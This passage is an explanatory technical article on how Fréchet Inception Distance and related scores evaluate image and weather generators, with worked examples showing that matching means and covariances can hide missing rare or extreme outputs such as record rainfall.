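# Fréchet Inception Distance and reconstruction loss as tests of generative models, and what they miss in rare and extreme outputs

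## What is being judged: realism, coverage and rare outputs

Researchers use Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and reconstruction loss to judge generative models, which are programs that generate images, video and simulated weather. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs, on average, from a set of real ones. Reconstruction loss measures how closely a model can reproduce a real example. Lower is better for both. Researchers also cite these scores as evidence that a model can produce rare and extreme outputs, such as the rainfall that causes a once-in-a-century flood, which is a much stronger claim than that its ordinary outputs look right.

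### Generators, latent vectors and features

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) defines a deep generative model as a neural network that learns a probability distribution from a finite set of examples, so that drawing from the learned distribution gives new examples resembling the originals. The true distribution is unknown, and the network is trained only on a sample from it. This matters far more for outputs that are rare in the sample than for common ones.

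Three families of model come up most often. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to tell generated examples from real ones. A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses an example into a short list of numbers and one that expands such a list back into an example. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps, using a network trained to predict the noise added to examples.

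All three generate outputs from a list of random numbers called the latent vector, z. These numbers are usually drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The generator, G, is the part of the model that turns z into an output, G(z). *ExGAN* (Bhatia, Jain and Hooi, 2021), a study of extreme rainfall, used latent vectors of only 20 numbers to produce rainfall maps of 64 by 64 pixels.

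An encoder is a trained network that works in the opposite direction, turning an image into a list of numbers called the image's features. Comparing raw pixels works badly because moving a photograph one pixel to the left changes thousands of values without changing anything a viewer would notice. Good features stay nearly the same under such a shift but change when the content changes. FID compares these features rather than the pixels themselves.

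### A thousand days of rain

Suppose that a rain gauge has recorded 1,000 daily totals, rounded so that only five values occur:

| Rain in the day (mm) | Number of days |
|---|---|
| 0 | 600 |
| 5 | 300 |
| 20 | 90 |
| 60 | 9 |
| 160 | 1 |

The mean is 4,000 mm divided by 1,000 days, or 4 mm a day. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 85.5 mm², and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 9.2 mm.

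Covariance extends the idea to two quantities and is the average product of their deviations from their means. If a second gauge catches half as much rain as the first every day, the covariance between the gauges is 42.75 mm². Randomly shuffling the second gauge's totals among the days leaves its mean and variance unchanged but reduces the covariance to about zero. For a list of quantities, such as the features of an image, a covariance matrix contains the covariance of every pair.

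A quantile is the value at a given position in the sorted list. The gauge caught 20 mm or less on 99% of the days, so the 0.99 quantile (the 99th percentile) is 20 mm. The tail is the part of a distribution beyond a high threshold, and the bulk is the rest. With the threshold at 20 mm, this record has a tail of ten days and a bulk of 990. The threshold is a choice; Bhatia and colleagues use the 95th percentile. If the 160 mm day had been dry, the mean would have been 3.84 mm instead of 4 mm.

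### Three meanings of "rare"

People use "rare" for at least three different things, and a model that copes with one of them may fail at another.

A rare category is a kind of thing with few examples. The self-driving car company Waymo (2026) gives the example of an elephant on the road, one of the scenes it generates to test its driving software. An elephant is a different kind of thing from what a car normally meets, not an extreme value of something familiar. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (2023) describes rarity largely as this kind of imbalance, in which one class has far fewer members than another. A generator can sometimes make up for the shortage by drawing on other data. Waymo built its simulator on Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos, so that it could depict situations the company's own fleet had never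 observed.

An extreme value is far out on some chosen scale, like the 160 mm day. Bhatia and colleagues call this scale the extremeness measure and use total rainfall over the map; ranking by the heaviest rain at any one pixel would put the same days in a different order. The extremeness probability τ of a sample is the chance that a real sample is more extreme on that measure. In the record above, a 60 mm day has τ = 0.001, because one day in 1,000 was wetter. Hydrologists define a 100-year flood as one with a 1 in 100 chance of being exceeded in any given year. For daily data, Bhatia and colleagues translate this into τ = 1/(365 × 100), or about 0.000027. A record of 1,000 days contains 0.027 such days on average.

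An unrecorded event is a magnitude or combination that the record lacks. The UK Government's *National Flood Resilience Review* (2016) added the storm surge of December 2013 (the part of the sea level due to wind and air pressure) to the highest astronomical tide of recent years, from September 2015. Together they would have raised the water at Great Yarmouth from 3.32 m to 3.58 m and flooded about 1,700 more properties than the 20 that flooded in 2013. The modellers used a slightly higher tide, so the damage figure errs on the high side. Counting past cases gives τ = 0 for this and every other unrecorded event, whether likely or absurd.

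These meanings can overlap. If the rain gauge had broken the day before the great storm, the 160 mm day would be both an unrecorded event and an extreme value. They also depend on which record is used. The 2024 rainfall in Dubai was roughly twice the highest value for the region in the data used to train two AI weather models, yet both forecast it up to eight days ahead. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites the explanation that the training data included similar storms from other parts of the world.

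Researchers have tested the difference between extreme values and unrecorded events most thoroughly in weather forecasting. Messori and colleagues conclude from 73 studies that AI models compete well with physics-based ones on extremes that the training data contain, while physics-based models generally still do better on record-breaking events. But nearly all the evidence on record-breaking events comes from models that issue a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that such a model learns to predict the average of the possible futures, so it will underestimate the peaks whether or not it can extrapolate. They tested four AI systems that issue a range of forecasts. All four beat the leading physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records set in 2022 at almost every lead time and margin,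 but the gains for wind shrank as the records got more extreme. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports the same for heat, and adds that its results do not rule out limits to extrapolation.

So learned models are not always limited to the range of their training data. But a forecast starts from the observed state of the atmosphere, which helps it go beyond that range. A generator that starts from 20 random numbers doesn't have that information.

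### Why anyone generates extremes

Rare outputs usually matter because somebody must prepare for an event and has too few examples of it. In January 2014 south-east England had 30% more rain than in any earlier January for over a century. Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues (2017), in *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate*, had 210 months of winter-half-year observations, so they simulated 22,400 months with a physics-based climate model. They found that the region had a 7% chance of breaking its monthly record in any given winter. The flood could have been anticipated, but not from the observations alone. The UK Government tested its flood maps more crudely, by raising the rain of January 2014 by 30%.

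Generative models could produce such samples faster. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on 268 storms over south-east Texas. Given a storm's first hours, the model generates complete alternative storms in minutes, which engineers can run through a model of a catchment. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) generates a thousand 66-hour weather sequences that all end in the same disaster, so that planners can study how it could develop. Some of the sequences may not be physically realistic.

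Banks and insurers have a similar need. *Beyond the Norm*, a survey by Gu, Zhang and Wang (2025), describes Tail-GAN, which generates price histories for stress-testing portfolios. Its training targets Value-at-Risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with some small stated probability, and expected shortfall, the average loss when that happens. *A Wasserstein GAN-based climate scenario generator for risk management and insurance* (2026) applies a GAN to soil subsidence, also to estimate measures such as Value-at-Risk. Developers of safety-critical machines use simulation to test dangerous cases before the machines encounter them in the real world. Waymo's cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, but the company still regards some events as almost impossible to capture at scale on real roads.

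These uses require different things from a generator. An engineer checking whether a sea wall would hold against a surge on the highest tide needs the generated surge to be physically possible, and can estimate its frequency later. An insurer deciding how much capital to set aside most needs to know how often such surges occur.

Ordinary generative models serve neither purpose well. Gu and colleagues note that GANs and variational autoencoders tend to concentrate on the dense middle of the data and represent extremes poorly. With plain random sampling, even a perfect generator would need 36,500 draws on average to produce one sample at least as extreme as the 100-year flood (τ = 1/36,500).

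### Fidelity, coverage, memorisation and generalisation

Fidelity is how closely each generated sample resembles real data. An elephant with five legs fails on fidelity, and so does a flood map that shows rain falling in perfect squares. Coverage is how much of the variety in real data the generated samples include. A generator that produced only dry days would have high fidelity, since most real days are dry, but poor coverage.

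Tail coverage is the narrower question of whether a model generates rare or extreme cases, in the right forms and at the right frequency. A generator could reproduce the 990 bulk days of the rain record perfectly and have no tail coverage. A model can also get the forms right but the frequency wrong. Tsao and colleagues found a close generated match for about 45% of the most severe 2% of storms in their reference set. An equally large catalogue of observed storms matched 33%, a difference within the statistical uncertainty. By that test, the model supplies the right kinds of storm about as well as real data would, but it tends to generate longer and wetter storms. When they withheld Hurricane Harvey and other severe storms from training and then gave the model one hour of Harvey's rain, the median generated storm put 268 mm on two Houston catchments in 24 hours, compared with 168 mm in the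 reference data. They therefore advise using the generated storms as scenarios and calibrating them before estimating probabilities from them.

A generative model memorises when it returns its training examples or slight variations on them. This complicates evaluation because copies are realistic by definition, and a full set of them is also varied. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) gives a toy example with points in a plane. One generated set lies very close to the training points, and the other consists of new points from the same distribution. A test designed to detect copying separates the two sets clearly (−3.74 against −0.04), while the Fréchet distance to the training data, the formula behind FID, is almost identical for both. *PALATE* (2025) describes fidelity and coverage scores, including FID, as generally ineffective at detecting memorisation, and argues for evaluating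 fidelity, coverage and memorisation together.

Generalisation is the hardest of these terms to define. In the weaker sense, a model generalises if its outputs are new but still belong to the distribution the training data came from. In the stronger sense, which matters for the surge on the highest tide, it generalises if it is correct about cases the training data never contained. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) lists a formal definition of generalisation as an open problem.

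Two generative models trained on different samples can produce similar outputs before either has found the direction in which the data vary most. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) shows this by exactly solving a very simple case, a linear model of normally distributed data in which one direction varies more than all the others. The paper compares two such models by giving both the same latent vector. With very few examples, each model reproduces its training data. With more, the two models' outputs converge, but each model finds the dominant direction only when the number of examples per dimension passes 1/β², where β is the extra variance in that direction. For β = 0.5 the threshold is four examples per dimension, and by the paper's formula the two models already agree there to about 0.94 on a scale that ends at 1.

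### What the two scores measure

FID measures how alike two sets of samples look on average. An encoder turns the real and generated images into features, and the score compares the mean and covariance of the two sets of features, so it applies to a set of images rather than to any single one.

Reconstruction loss measures how closely a generator can reproduce a given example. In the version most relevant to extremes, a search adjusts the latent vector z to bring G(z) as close as possible to a chosen real image. The loss is the remaining squared error, averaged over the test images. If each of the 1,000 days of rain came with a map, FID would compare the whole collection of maps with a generated collection, while reconstruction loss would show how closely the generator can reproduce the map of the 160 mm day.

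## How FID is computed and read

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. Their main proposal was that the two networks of a GAN should learn at different speeds, and they needed a score to show that this gave better images. FID then became the standard score. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, point out that researchers now use it to choose architectures and settings as well as to report results, so in practice it defines what counts as progress.

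### From images to averages

The encoder is Inception-v3, a network trained to classify the object in a photograph. Its training set, ImageNet, has 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes, such as fox squirrel and moving van. FID uses the 2,048 outputs of the network's last pooling layer, just before classification, as the image's features.

Heusel and colleagues passed every training image through the network and computed a list m_w of the means of the 2,048 features, along with the features' covariance matrix C_w. They then generated 50,000 images and computed m and C in the same way. Each covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and FID uses only these entries and the means to compare the two sets of images.

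The mean and covariance of the real images don't depend on the generator being tested, so researchers often reuse values that someone else has computed. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026), for instance, uses the means and covariances supplied with an existing evaluation program for its ImageNet experiments.

The two pairs of statistics go into one formula:

FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^(1/2))

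The part before the plus sign compares the averages. It takes the difference between the generated and real averages for each of the 2,048 features, squares it, and adds up the results.

The rest of the formula compares the spreads. Tr stands for trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The diagonal of a covariance matrix contains the variances, so Tr(C) is the total variance of the generated features and Tr(C_w) that of the real ones. The matrix (C C_w)^(1/2), which gives C C_w when multiplied by itself, measures how far the two sets spread out in the same directions. If the covariances are identical, this matrix is C itself, and C + C − 2C is zero. A generator that matches both the averages and the covariances therefore has an FID of 0.

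### One feature, then two

The formula is easier to follow with a single feature. Let its real values X have mean a and standard deviation σ, and its generated values Y have mean a′ and standard deviation σ′. Now pair every real value with a generated one and ask how large the squared gap between partners is on average. Write each value as its mean plus a deviation. When the gap is squared, the terms that multiply a mean by a deviation average out to zero, which leaves

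average of (X − Y)² = (a − a′)² + σ² + σ′² − 2rσσ′

where r is the correlation between partners, a number from −1 to 1. The pairing affects only r, so the best pairing is the one with the highest correlation. Two normal distributions allow r = 1: give each value the partner that lies equally many standard deviations from its own mean. The last three terms then collapse into a square:

squared distance = (a − a′)² + (σ − σ′)²

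With one feature, FID is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. This equals the smallest average squared gap over all ways of pairing values from the two fitted normal distributions.

The rain gauge record has a mean of 4 mm and a variance of 85.5 mm². If a generator reproduced the record but added 1 mm to every day, its squared distance from the record would be 1 mm². If it instead doubled every total, the mean would be 8 mm and the standard deviation would double, so the squared distance would be 4² + 85.5 = 101.5 mm². Rainfall is far from normally distributed, but the formula is still exact here because both altered records keep the shape of the original.

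With more features the means still separate from the spreads, as a short proof in *Poolformer* (2025) shows, but the spreads now include how features vary together. Suppose there are two features with these statistics:

| | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Means | 2 and 3 | 3 and 5 |
| Variances | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Covariance | 4 | −4 |

The means contribute (3 − 2)² + (5 − 3)² = 5. The spread term uses the product of the generated covariance matrix and the real one. The top-left entry of the product is 5 × 5 − 4 × 4 = 9, the top-right entry is 5 × 4 − 4 × 5 = 0, and by symmetry the bottom row is 0 and 9. The square root of the product has 3s on its diagonal, so its trace is 6. The spread term is then 10 + 10 − 2 × 6 = 8, and the total is 13.

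All four variances are 5, so comparing one feature at a time would have found no difference in spread. The entire 8 comes from the covariance. If one feature responded to boats and the other to water, real photographs would tend to have both or neither, while this generator's images would tend to have one without the other, such as a boat on dry land.

The one-feature rule still applies if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees. In the direction where both features rise together, the real images have a standard deviation of 3 and the generated images 1. In the direction where one feature rises as the other falls, the real images have a standard deviation of 1 and the generated images 3. The sum is again (3 − 1)² + (1 − 3)² = 8.

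### Why two moments, and why a normal distribution

Heusel and colleagues started from the fact that two distributions are the same if every function in a rich enough family has the same average under both. Polynomials are the usual family, and their averages are the moments: the averages of the values themselves, of their squares and products, of their cubes, and so on. A full comparison would require infinitely many moments. They kept the first two, mean and covariance, "for practical reasons", without elaborating. They probably stopped there because 2,048 features have about 1.4 billion third moments, too many to estimate accurately from 50,000 images.

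The Fréchet distance is defined between distributions, and a mean and covariance do not determine a distribution, so computing FID requires assuming a shape. FID uses the normal distribution because it has the maximum entropy for a given mean and covariance, which means roughly that it adds the least additional structure. That is a reason to choose it when nothing else is known, but it is not evidence that Inception features are normally distributed, and Borji (2021) warns in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* that they may not be.

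Even if the features aren't Gaussian, the true squared distance between the two distributions is at least as large as the value the formula gives from their means and covariances. Gelbrich published this theorem in 1990, and Wu (2026) cites it in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*. With enough images, a high FID therefore establishes that the features of the two sets differ, but a low FID doesn't establish that they agree, since two distributions can have the same mean and covariance and still differ.

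### Where the name comes from

The distance in FID is named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. In 1957 he took up Paul Lévy's proposal for a distance between probability distributions and worked out the one-dimensional case by the pairing argument above. Dowson and Landau (1982), in *The Fréchet distance between multivariate normal distributions*, extended the distance to several dimensions and derived the formula with the matrix square root. They also showed that the covariance part is itself a proper distance between covariance matrices. FID is unrelated to the distance between curves in Fréchet's 1906 thesis, which textbooks explain as the shortest leash that lets a person and a dog each walk along their own path.

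Many papers call the same quantity the Wasserstein-2 distance. Wu considers the name a matter of convention and quotes the mathematician Rüschendorf, who tentatively suggested that a historically correct name would credit Gini, Dall'Aglio, Kantorovich, Vasershtein and Mallows.

### The score that FID replaced

The Inception Score uses the same network but does read its class names. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, wanted an automatic substitute for human judges, whose verdicts changed with the set-up of the task and became harsher once they got feedback on their mistakes. A good generator, they reasoned, should produce images that the network can classify with confidence, and the set as a whole should include many classes. For each image x, the network gives a list of class probabilities p(y|x). Averaging these lists over all the images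 gives p(y). The score is

Inception Score = exp(average over images of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y)))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities departs from another. Higher is better. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, show that it must lie between 1 and 1,000. If a generator's images fall equally into ten classes and the network is certain about every one, the score is 10. If they all belong to one class, it is 1.

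Salimans and colleagues found that the Inception Score agreed well with human judgement. Heusel and colleagues' main objection was that its calculation doesn't use real images. The score also doesn't measure variety within a class. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) note in *Are GANs Created Equal?* that a model that generates a single image per class can have a perfect Inception Score, while its FID will be bad.

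Barratt and Sharma give an example in which the Inception Score is highest for extreme outputs. The real data are single numbers from two overlapping bell curves, centred on −1 and 1. A generator that outputs only plus and minus infinity scores higher than the true distribution, and higher than any other generator, because a classifier can always tell its two groups apart.

### Six ways to spoil a face

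To show that FID was better, Heusel and colleagues randomly selected 50,000 images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They damaged the images in six ways and compared each damaged set with the whole collection.

| Corruption | Levels tested | Share of images affected |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise blended into the image | 25%, 50%, 75% noise | All |
| Blur | Kernel widths of 1, 2 and 4 | All |
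| Five black rectangles | 25%, 50%, 75% of image size | All |
| Swirl around the centre | Strengths of 1, 2 and 4 | All |
| Salt-and-pepper noise (pixels turned black or white) | 10%, 20%, 30% of pixels | All |
| ImageNet pictures in place of faces | Whole images replaced | 25%, 50%, 75% |

FID rose with every step of every corruption. The Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, moved the wrong way.

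This is good evidence that FID gets worse as visible damage increases. But the comparison was a little unfair to the Inception Score because it used faces, and Barratt and Sharma argue that the Inception Score is misleading for any images other than ImageNet's. Mixing ImageNet pictures into a set of faces adds clear objects from many classes, which raises the Inception Score.

The right-hand column matters more for rare outputs. Five of the corruptions altered every image in the set, and the sixth replaced at least a quarter of them. Heusel and colleagues did not test sets in which only one image in a hundred or a thousand was damaged, nor did they remove the most unusual faces to see whether the score would change. Their experiment therefore provides no evidence about how FID responds to rare defects or missing extremes, and it does not support claims about a model's tail coverage.

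### What moves the score

Lucic and colleagues later split data sets in two, treated one half as the real images, and varied the number of classes in the other half from one to all ten. FID was highly sensitive to the missing classes. *Quality Evaluation of GANs Using Cross Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2019) reports a similar test that kept every class but reduced the number of distinct images in each. FID also detected this loss. The Inception Score did not detect it on two data sets, including ImageNet, and gave inconsistent results on two others.

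FID detects a generator that leaves out common groups or keeps repeating itself, which is an advance on the Inception Score. But leaving out one of ten about equally common classes removes a tenth of the data, while leaving out the ten tail days in the rain record removes only a hundredth.

Lee and Kim extend the rotation used in the boats example to all 2,048 dimensions, which splits an FID into contributions from separate directions that add up to the total. They applied this to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, using COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, as the reference set. The FID was 14.6. A single direction accounted for 24% of it, and the next two for 3.8% and 2.5%.

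Comparing these directions with 24 photographic concepts, such as a single clean subject as opposed to a cluttered scene, showed that the largest direction was mainly simplicity of composition. The generated images were on average 0.69 standard deviations simpler than the real ones. The next direction was a looser mixture of brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor setting. It showed no shift in the mean, but the generated images had only 0.56 times the variance of the real ones, so the generator was producing too narrow a range. One would expect a comparison of means and covariances to find both a shift of the whole set and a loss of ordinary variety.

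FID can get worse even as individual images improve. When Lee and Kim increased the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50, images scored higher on ImageReward, an automatic measure of single-image quality, but FID rose. A researcher who chose the setting with the lowest FID would therefore have chosen worse images by that measure. Two thirds of the rise in FID lay along the simplicity direction, as the images became cleaner and less like the cluttered ones in COCO.

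### No absolute scale

FID has no natural unit and no fixed threshold for a good result. Heusel and colleagues show generated faces at FIDs of 500, 300, 133, 100, 45, 13 and 3, which gives some feel for the numbers, but only for faces. Lucic and colleagues measured the FID between two separate samples of 10,000 real images from each data set. They also trained seven kinds of GAN on each data set, and the last column below gives the best average result.

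| Data set | Real against real | Best GAN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.25 | 6.7 |
| CelebA (faces) | 2.27 | 30.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.60 | 21.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) | 5.19 | 55.2 |

An FID of 5 equals the score of real photographs on CIFAR-10 but is four times the score of real images on MNIST. Real images score above 0 largely because FID comes out too high when samples are limited. A generator can score better than fresh real images. Lucic and colleagues point out that a generator that merely stored the training images would score perfectly.

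Scores can also differ for reasons unrelated to the generator. Borji reports that software libraries resize images slightly differently before the images reach the encoder, and that such details can change the result drastically. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* uses one copy of the Inception network for ImageNet and another for CIFAR-10, each with its own stored reference statistics. This is normal practice, so two FIDs are comparable only if they were computed with the same reference set, number of images and software.

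One remedy is to report reference values next to each score. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026), a study of models that add signs of disease to healthy scans, gives two with every FID. One is the FID between two batches of real scans of the same class, which shows how much the score varies when both batches are real. The other is the FID between healthy scans and real diseased ones. The study counts generated scans as successful, in the sense that they differ from healthy data by the right amount, if they are as far from the healthy scans as real diseased scans are. But scans that had changed in some quite different way could be just as far from the healthy ones, and only an FID measured directly against real diseased scans would begin to distinguish them from scans with realistic signs of disease.

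## Why matching averages and spreads says little about tails

If the features of two image sets have the same means and covariances, the FID between them is 0, but their tails can still differ greatly.

### Different distributions at distance zero

Repeat the rain gauge record three times, to make 3,000 days, and compare it with a generator that never produces a 160 mm day:

| Rain in the day (mm) | Days in the record | Days from the generator |
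|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 1,923 |
| 5 | 900 | 772 |
| 20 | 270 | 254 |
| 60 | 27 | 51 |
| 160 | 3 | 0 |

Both columns have a mean of 4 mm and a variance of 85.5 mm², so the Fréchet distance between them is exactly 0. The generated record lacks the 160 mm days, which lowers its variance, but its 24 extra days of 60 mm restore it. A drain designed from the generated record would handle 60 mm of rain in a day but flood at 160 mm.

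*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) states the general result for any distance that depends only on means and covariances and is zero when they agree. If a distribution P has finite variance and isn't a single point, some different distribution Q is at distance zero from it. If P isn't normal, Q can be the normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. If P is normal, Q can be the distribution that goes one standard deviation up or down from the mean with equal probability, independently along each of the uncorrelated directions in which P varies. For a standard normal P in one dimension, this Q takes only the values −1 and 1, so it never goes beyond one standard deviation, while P does so 32% of the time.

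A distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real data can also have very extreme values. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *MIND* how to build, for any mean and covariance, a finite set of weighted points that matches both and so has an FID of 0. For 2,048 uncorrelated features of equal variance, their method gives 4,096 points, each about 45 standard deviations from the mean on one feature and exactly at the mean on all the others.

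A mean and covariance determine a normal distribution completely, including its tails, but features aren't always normally distributed. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) point out in *Demystifying MMD GANs* that Inception features are never negative and that about 2% of them are typically exactly zero. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) applied three standard tests of normality to the features of 30,000 COCO photographs, and all three rejected it overwhelmingly. FID would do no harm if a generator's features departed from the normal shape in the same way as the real ones, but it can't establish whether they do.

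### A heavy tail with an ordinary variance

The Student t distribution is a bell curve whose tails thin out much more slowly than those of a normal distribution. Its "degrees of freedom" set how slowly, and fewer means heavier tails. With 3 degrees of freedom the variance is 3, so dividing every value by √3 gives a variance of 1. The Fréchet distance from a standard normal distribution is then 0. The chance of a value more than x standard deviations from the mean, on either side, is

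1 − (2/π)(arctan x + x/(1 + x²))

| Distance from the mean | Scaled t, 3 degrees of freedom | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 standard deviation | 18% | 32% |
| More than 2 | 4.1% | 4.6% |
| More than 3 | 1.4% | 0.27% |
| More than 5 | 0.32% | 0.00006% |

Values beyond 5 standard deviations are roughly 5,600 times as common under the t distribution as under the normal. A set of 50,000 samples, the number Heusel and colleagues generated for FID, would contain on average about 160 such values under the t distribution and 0.03 under the normal. If real storm intensities followed the t distribution and a generator's followed the normal, the generator would get a perfect score but almost never produce a severe storm.

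Tam and Engelhardt (2025) ran a 32-feature version of this comparison in *Assessing the Distributional Fidelity of Synthetic Chest X-rays*. They used five t distributions, ranging from 100 degrees of freedom, which is nearly normal, down to 2.01. The true Fréchet distance from the normal distribution is 0 for all five.

### The cost of leaving out a rare group

Two different distributions have exactly the same mean and covariance only by design or by chance. A more common failure is a generator that reproduces typical outputs perfectly but leaves out a rare kind.

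Suppose that the bulk has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on some feature. A fraction ε of the real data belongs to a group centred Δ standard deviations away, with the same spread, and the generator never produces that group. The real mean is then εΔ, and the real variance is 1 + ε(1−ε)Δ². Putting these into the one-feature formula gives

distance = (εΔ)² + (√(1 + ε(1−ε)Δ²) − 1)²

For a group 10 standard deviations away:

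| Share of real data omitted (ε) | Distance | Shift of every sample with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5.7 | 2.4 standard deviations |
| 1 in 100 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.000026 | 0.005 |

If a model leaves out one case in a thousand, however bizarre or disastrous, the Fréchet distance rises by the same amount as if every sample had moved by a twentieth of a standard deviation. When the omitted group is small, the distance it adds is proportional to the square of its share of the data, so omitting a group a tenth as common adds about a hundredth as much. If the same events become a tenth as common, an insurer's expected loss from them falls only to a tenth.

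FID is good at detecting the loss of common groups. Chen compared eight measures on sets of 200 images, and FID was the best at detecting the loss of two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, a fifth of the data, with a success rate of 93%.

A set of images can have an excellent FID even if it is far too small to contain rare scenes. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 real photographs from ImageNet's training set, less than 1% of it, and computed their FID against the whole set. The FID was 4.13, and it fell to 0.85 with 50,000 photographs. A scene that occurs once in 100,000 images would be absent from about nine in ten sets of 10,000.

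### When one sample outweighs the rest

FID can also be too sensitive to extremes, because variance squares each deviation and so gives heavy weight to values far from the mean. The 160 mm day is 0.1% of the rain record but accounts for about 28% of its variance. Replacing it with a dry day gives a distance of 2.06 mm², the same as adding about 1.4 mm to every day.

In the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the 0.32% of values beyond 5 standard deviations contribute 25% of the variance, so any estimate of the variance depends on how many of them the sample contains. The largest of 50,000 values is typically about 28 standard deviations from the mean. In one sample in a hundred, it is more than 128 standard deviations away, and that single value raises the estimated variance by about a third or more.

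By the formula, such a batch scores about 0.02 against the true distribution. A generator that never went beyond 5 standard deviations would score about 0.017, so a generator with exactly the right tail will sometimes score worse than one that cuts the tail off there. At 2 degrees of freedom or fewer, the variance is infinite and the estimate never settles, even with more samples. The problem is probably worse for physical quantities such as rainfall totals than for Inception features, because each Inception feature is an average over many positions in the image.

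### Noise that scores better than photographs

Chen also exploited the gap by starting with 512 small images of random noise and adjusting their pixels, with the encoder fixed, until the mean and covariance of their Inception features approached those of a reference set from ImageNet. The resulting images still look like noise, yet their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 real photographs outside the reference set. A repeat with CIFAR-10 gave 31.1 for the noise and 76.0 for real images.

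The real photographs score so badly because 512 images are far too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features. The noise images avoid that sampling error because the procedure fitted them to the same reference set used for scoring, which no ordinary generator does. The experiment shows that a low FID doesn't guarantee even a recognisable picture, but it doesn't show how often real generators score well because of what FID misses.

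Similar tests on features alone, without images, separate the two effects. For the first row below, Chen built a set of features that fall into two clusters and adjusted it to match the reference sample's mean and covariance exactly. The other rows use random draws from a normal distribution fitted to the reference sample, after reducing the features to 128 dimensions. DINO is a different encoder. All comparisons used 2,500 samples per set.

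| Comparison on CIFAR-10 | Held-out real features | Artificial features |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, all 2,048 Inception features | 19.5 | 0.003 |
| Fitted normal, Inception | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Fitted normal, DINO | 76.5 | 33.9 |

The artificial features again have an advantage because they were fitted to the reference sample. Chen therefore ran a fairer version, in which the two-cluster features matched the moments of the underlying distribution rather than those of the sample. With 2,000 samples, FID was 24.5 for the artificial features and 24.3 for real ones. With 25,000, both scores fell but remained nearly equal, at 2.00 and 1.99 respectively.

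FID can even improve when outputs become slightly less extreme. When Chen shrank every feature 10% of the way towards its average, FID with 2,500 samples improved from 19.50 to 19.43. The difference is tiny, but the score should have got worse, because a generator that shrinks everything towards the average produces weaker extremes.

### Four replacements and the missing group

Several newer scores use more than the mean and covariance. The comparison below uses the group from the table above, which makes up one case in a thousand and lies 10 standard deviations from the mean on one feature. For each score, it gives the shift of every sample on that feature that would change the score as much as omitting the group does. For FID, that shift is 0.05 standard deviations. The calculations assume normally distributed, uncorrelated features with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a generator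 that is perfect apart from the omission. They measure how much weight a score gives to the missing group, not how many images are needed to distinguish the effect from chance.

**KID.** Bińkowski and colleagues introduced the Kernel Inception Distance, a form of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A kernel k is a function that measures how similar two images' features are. The squared MMD is the average similarity of two real images, plus the average similarity of two generated ones, minus twice the average similarity of a real and a generated one. If the two distributions are the same, the terms cancel. KID uses

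k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³

where d is the number of features and x·y is the sum of the products of corresponding features. Multiplying out the cube shows that KID compares means, second moments and third moments, so it also responds to skewness, the lopsidedness of a distribution.

KID also compares third moments, which helps a lot when there is only one feature. The missing group changes the mean by only 0.01 but the third moment by 1.03, and KID changes as much as it would if every sample moved by 0.29 standard deviations. With 2,048 features the advantage disappears, because KID weights the squared differences in the first, second and third moments by 3/d, 3/d² and 1/d³, where d is the number of features. The difference in means then dominates, and the equivalent shift is only 0.01 standard deviations.

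KID can also miss differences in the tails because it compares only the first three moments. A t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, scaled to unit variance, matches a standard normal in those moments, so the KID between them is 0, even though the t distribution exceeds 5 standard deviations about 2,300 times as often. In Chen's experiment, KID and FID scores were no worse for the noise images than for real photographs. *Refereeing the Referees* (2024), which compares tests for generators used in the precision sciences, notes that a fourth-power kernel likewise misses differences beyond the fourth moment.

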